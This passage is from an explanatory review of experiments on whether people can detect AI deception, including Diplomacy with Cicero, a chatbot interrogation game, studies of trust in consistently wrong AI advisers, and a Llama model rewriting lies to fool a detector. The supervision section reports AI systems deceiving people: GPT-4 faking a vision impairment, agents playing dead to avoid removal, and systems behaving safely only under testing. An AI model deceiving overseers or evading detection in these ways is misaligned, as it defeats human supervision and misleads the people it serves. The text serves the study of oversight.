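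On a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, people who rarely suspect anyone can't score much above 50% accuracy, even if their few suspicions are usually right. The odds ratio avoids this problem by dividing the odds that someone suspects a statement when it is a lie by the odds that they suspect it when it is true. A person who can't tell lies from truths scores 1.

Bond and DePaulo's average odds ratio was 1.46. Players judging one another's messages in the Cicero games had an odds ratio of about 1.7, but there were only 45 lies, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 4.2. In Peskov and colleagues' two test games, players suspected 20% of the lies and 5.5% of the truths, an odds ratio of about 4.4. The interval is roughly 3.0 to 6.5, but it should be wider because the same players judged many messages.

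The players in Peskov and colleagues' study were therefore clearly better at telling lies from truths than typical judges of written statements. They had experience of the game, weeks to think, other players to consult, and moves to check statements against. We can't tell from the study which of these helped.

### Does asking questions help?

In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to a science festival in Italy questioned two chatbots, knowing that one of them might lie. Each visitor first read a short case, such as one in which one of the chatbots had sent an offensive email from a festival's account. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One had instructions to tell the truth, and the other had permission to deceive. The visitor could ask each chatbot up to four questions, then chose which one to shut off.

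Visitors chose correctly in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, when guessing would get 50%. The 95% interval is 52% to 61%, so they were probably better than chance, but not by much. Those who asked all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, so being able to ask questions doesn't guarantee good detection. These results don't isolate the effect of questions, because no group judged the AIs without asking any, and visitors decided when to stop.

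The deceptive AI left clues that few visitors seem to have used. It hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful AI, and asked questions back three times as often. A program that used four such features picked the deceptive AI 75.6% of the time. Always choosing the AI that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time. Most visitors put similar questions to both AIs, and many asked about details of the case. Candussio and colleagues suggest that visitors who did this were testing what the AIs claimed, while the best clues were in how the AIs spoke.

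Conversation can also help the deceiver. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult two-choice questions, mostly about science and probability, and then got advice on five of them. In one of the four experiments, some people discussed each question with a language model, while others saw only a one-line hint saying which answer the model recommended. The conversations were much more persuasive than the hints. They gave people both arguments and the chance to ask questions, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

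### Players and spectators

Researchers could test whether taking part helps people detect deception by giving spectators the same transcript and asking them the same question as the players. Nobody seems to have done this with an AI traitor. Banerjee and colleagues' study is a partial substitute because experts read human-only Diplomacy games, but GPT-4 made the final list of suspected lies.

Bond and DePaulo found 11 human experiments that varied whether the liar was talking to the judge or to a third party. Judges who took part in the conversation were slightly better at telling lies from truths than onlookers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In five experiments that measured trust, those who took part believed the speaker more. This is fairly direct evidence that talking to a liar makes people more trusting without making them much better at detection.

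Spectators of an AI game might still do better than players, since they have more time and don't have to write messages or protect themselves. But they wouldn't know what players had heard in private. Bystanders in Mafia are easy to compare with spectators because the main chat is public, which puts the two in similar positions.

### A liar who notices suspicion

A traitor in a live game can respond to suspicion by denying an accusation, changing the subject or blaming somebody else, which a speaker on a recording can't do. In Candussio and colleagues' games, visitors who directly accused an AI were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. The researchers suggest either that an accusation gives the AI a chance to deny it convincingly, or that people who accuse have already made up their minds.

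Neither explanation has been tested, because visitors chose whether to accuse. The gap is also just small enough to be chance. To isolate the effect of accusing, researchers could randomly assign half the players to make an accusation and the other half to ask neutral questions. They would also need to examine how both AIs respond, since the truthful one may handle an accusation badly.

Pfründer and colleagues studied how liars adapt when a program judges them instead of a person. They gave human participants and the language model Llama 3.3 written statements that a lie-detection program had classified correctly, and asked them to rewrite each one to change the program's verdict without changing the meaning. Participants and the model could try up to ten times, and saw the program's new verdict and confidence after each attempt.

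Llama made 90.6% of the lies pass as true, compared with 52.7% for people, but it succeeded only 4.2% of the time at making truths look like lies. Pfründer and colleagues attribute this to Llama making general wording changes that signal truth, whereas people targeted particular signs of deception. The experiment had no group that worked without feedback, and it doesn't show that people would believe the rewritten lies. But it suggests that a language model can remove many of the signs that a program relies on to detect lies.

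### Knowing how many liars there are

Players of Mafia and Werewolf normally know how many traitors to look for. They therefore know that somebody is lying, and they can check their suspicions against the number, because clearing one player makes the others more suspect. The experienced Werewolf players' success in Ye and colleagues' study is consistent with this advantage, but they also had a Seer's information, and the researchers never varied what players knew about the number of traitors.

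Candussio and colleagues told visitors that exactly one of the two AIs could lie, but the visitors still didn't detect deception well. Telling people how many liars there are may mostly change how many people they suspect. Bond and DePaulo found that groups that caught more lies also tended to doubt more truths. They concluded that the groups differed mainly in how readily they suspected people, rather than in how well they could tell who was lying. To test the effect of announcing the number in a game, researchers would need to tell one group how many traitors there are, tell another only that there might be some, and score both on right and wrong accusations.

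### The price of a false accusation

Laboratory participants who call an honest stranger a liar usually face no consequences. In Diplomacy, a false accusation may lose the accuser an ally, and in Mafia it may eliminate an innocent player. These consequences plausibly make players reluctant to accuse others, but no game experiment has varied them.

People still seem somewhat reluctant to accuse others of lying even when doing so has only minor consequences. Bond and DePaulo propose that people avoid calling a statement a lie because it implies that the speaker is a liar, which is a serious charge. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged statements with advice from a program and, as the title indicates, wrongly overruled it when it rated a statement as deceptive with high confidence. This fits a general reluctance to accuse, but people might also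 have distrusted the program.

### Does suspicion build over time?

People who judge isolated statements seldom see the same speaker twice, so they can't learn how that person normally talks. In 21 experimental comparisons collected by Bond and DePaulo, people with some earlier exposure to a speaker were right about whether the speaker was lying 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those with none. These experiments isolate the benefit of familiarity, which is small. Across the wider set of studies, judges also believed familiar speakers more often.

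Games give people longer contact with a player, but that doesn't automatically improve their judgement. Players' F1 scores for identifying Cicero rose during a game, but this may only be because they became more willing to answer "AI". Giving Gemini the earlier chat in Avalon barely improved its ability to tell true messages from deceptive ones, though this tested a program rather than people.

Jones and colleagues measured how trust changes when an adviser keeps being wrong. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each discussion. Among students who initially disagreed with the always-wrong AI, the share it persuaded fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth.

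The fifth question was one the student had been unsure about, and the AI always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of students if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. Students in the last group had learned to trust the AI less, but it still persuaded most of them, when only about 40% would have switched by chance.

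### Finding out the truth

Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment without telling people the correct answers, and the AI's record made no reliable difference to how often it persuaded them. In the main comparison, when people learned the answers, an always-right AI persuaded them 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. When they did not learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. One of the experiments varied feedback separately from the AI's accuracy, so it isolates the effect of finding out what was true, which is how people learned whom to distrust.

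Orders in Diplomacy and quest results in Avalon give players some of this feedback during play. The feedback is weaker than in Jones and colleagues' experiment, because a failed quest doesn't show who failed it, and a Diplomacy player whose orders break a promise may have honestly changed plans. No game experiment has given this evidence to some people and withheld it from others, so its effect on human players has not been measured.

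A researcher could use Avalon to measure how much people gain from checking what players say against what happens in the game. Half the players would see the quest results and the other half only the chat. Hiding the results would make the game strange for the second group, but the researcher could still compare how well each group detects deception.

### Knowing that an AI is there

People who knew that a computer was playing suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as one another's, but that experiment couldn't separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of Cicero's mistakes and strong play. The visitors in Candussio and colleagues' games knew that both their suspects were AIs, so those games can't show the effect of disclosure either.

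Jones and colleagues found the opposite tendency with advisers. Their language model persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers, and it gained more from a good record. This does not show that people prefer advice labeled as AI. In the first experiment, for example, the instructions called the AI only "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct.

An AI's role may matter as much as whether people know it is an AI. An opponent has an obvious reason to mislead, while an adviser normally seems to be on the user's side. To separate these effects, researchers could show people identical messages while varying whether the sender is labelled as an AI and whether it is an opponent or an adviser.

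### From players to supervisors

People supervise AI systems by rating their answers during training, checking their work or reading records of what they did. Some researchers argue that games are relevant to this supervision. Besides Cicero, Park and colleagues cite AlphaStar and GPT-4 as examples of AI deception. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops as a distraction. GPT-4 got a person to solve an online test for it by pretending to have a vision impairment.

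Park and colleagues' most relevant example is a simulation in which researchers tried to remove AI agents that copied themselves too quickly. The agents learned to play dead during the test. Park and colleagues argue that a more capable system might likewise behave safely under testing to get released. This is a good argument that deception learned for one purpose can defeat a supervisor, but it doesn't show that people's detection rates in games predict how well supervisors would detect deception.

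Candussio and colleagues connect their game to a proposal for supervising AIs that know more than their human judges. Two AIs would argue for opposite answers, and the judge would decide which was right. The proposal depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. On the final question in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the AI persuaded people 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. The truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their answer.

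That result counts against the assumption, but it doesn't test debate, because nobody argued for the other side. The AIs in Candussio and colleagues' game also couldn't see each other's answers. In a debate, an honest AI could point out the other's false claims, and the judge might then notice what these players missed.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that tools developed for Diplomacy could help people deal with deception by language models, though they also write that the abilities they studied don't significantly endanger society. Peskov and colleagues are more cautious and warn that their game setup might not carry over directly to the real world.

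One reason for caution is that players expect lies. A Werewolf player has to suspect others to play well, but a person rating hundreds of answers may have no reason to suspect any of them. Players also usually learn the truth when the game ends. Jones and colleagues argue that such feedback may be uncommon elsewhere, because people tend to ask AI systems about things they don't know. People may learn late how the advice turned out, the outcome may depend on many other things, and some questions never get a definite answer. If such feedback is uncommon, supervisors may be worse than players at detecting deception.

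Supervisors can also have advantages that players lack. A game of Mafia takes about 15 minutes, and the discussions in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted just over a minute on average. A supervisor may have hours, access to independent records, and the ability to rerun the same system under different conditions. Poor detection in short conversations is therefore weaker evidence of how an investigator using these methods would perform than of how a rater who reads an answer once would.

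In most of these experiments, researchers also told the AI to deceive or gave it a role that required deception. Candussio and colleagues told both AIs that the one judged guilty would be shut off permanently, and gave one of them permission to lie. The hedging and counter-questions may be how GPT-4.1 plays a suspect. A system that misleads people because its training rewarded pleasing answers might not show these signs.

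Detection programs have a similar problem. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes programs that did well on several collections of lies but little better than chance on a new one, in which deception meant writing something that contradicted the writer's own beliefs. The researchers conclude that the earlier successes depended largely on peculiarities of those collections. A clue that works in one game may fail in the next for the same reason, and is even less likely to carry over to reports from an AI at work.

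The numbers are even less useful because Cicero, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 are well behind the models in public use in late 2026. Only new experiments with people can show whether newer models are easier or harder to catch.

Supervisors need to know both whether an AI was wrong and why. Jones and colleagues' students noticed that the always-wrong AI was often wrong, but they rated it about as likely to be mistaken (5.7 out of 7) as to be under instructions to mislead them (5.9), when the researchers had in fact told it to argue for wrong answers. Games avoid this difficulty because the rules tell everyone that a traitor has a reason to lie. Outside a game, a supervisor who mistakes deception for error might correct one answer without fixing the cause.

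Giving supervisors a lie-detection program would help only if they used it well. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* measures how well people separate lies from truths by AUC, the probability that someone rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth. Guessing scores 0.5. An accurate program scored 0.90 on its own, but people who saw its advice scored only 0.76. People who saw a poor program's advice scored 0.57, about the same as that program's 0.54. The accurate program's advice helped people, but they lost much of the benefit by overruling it.
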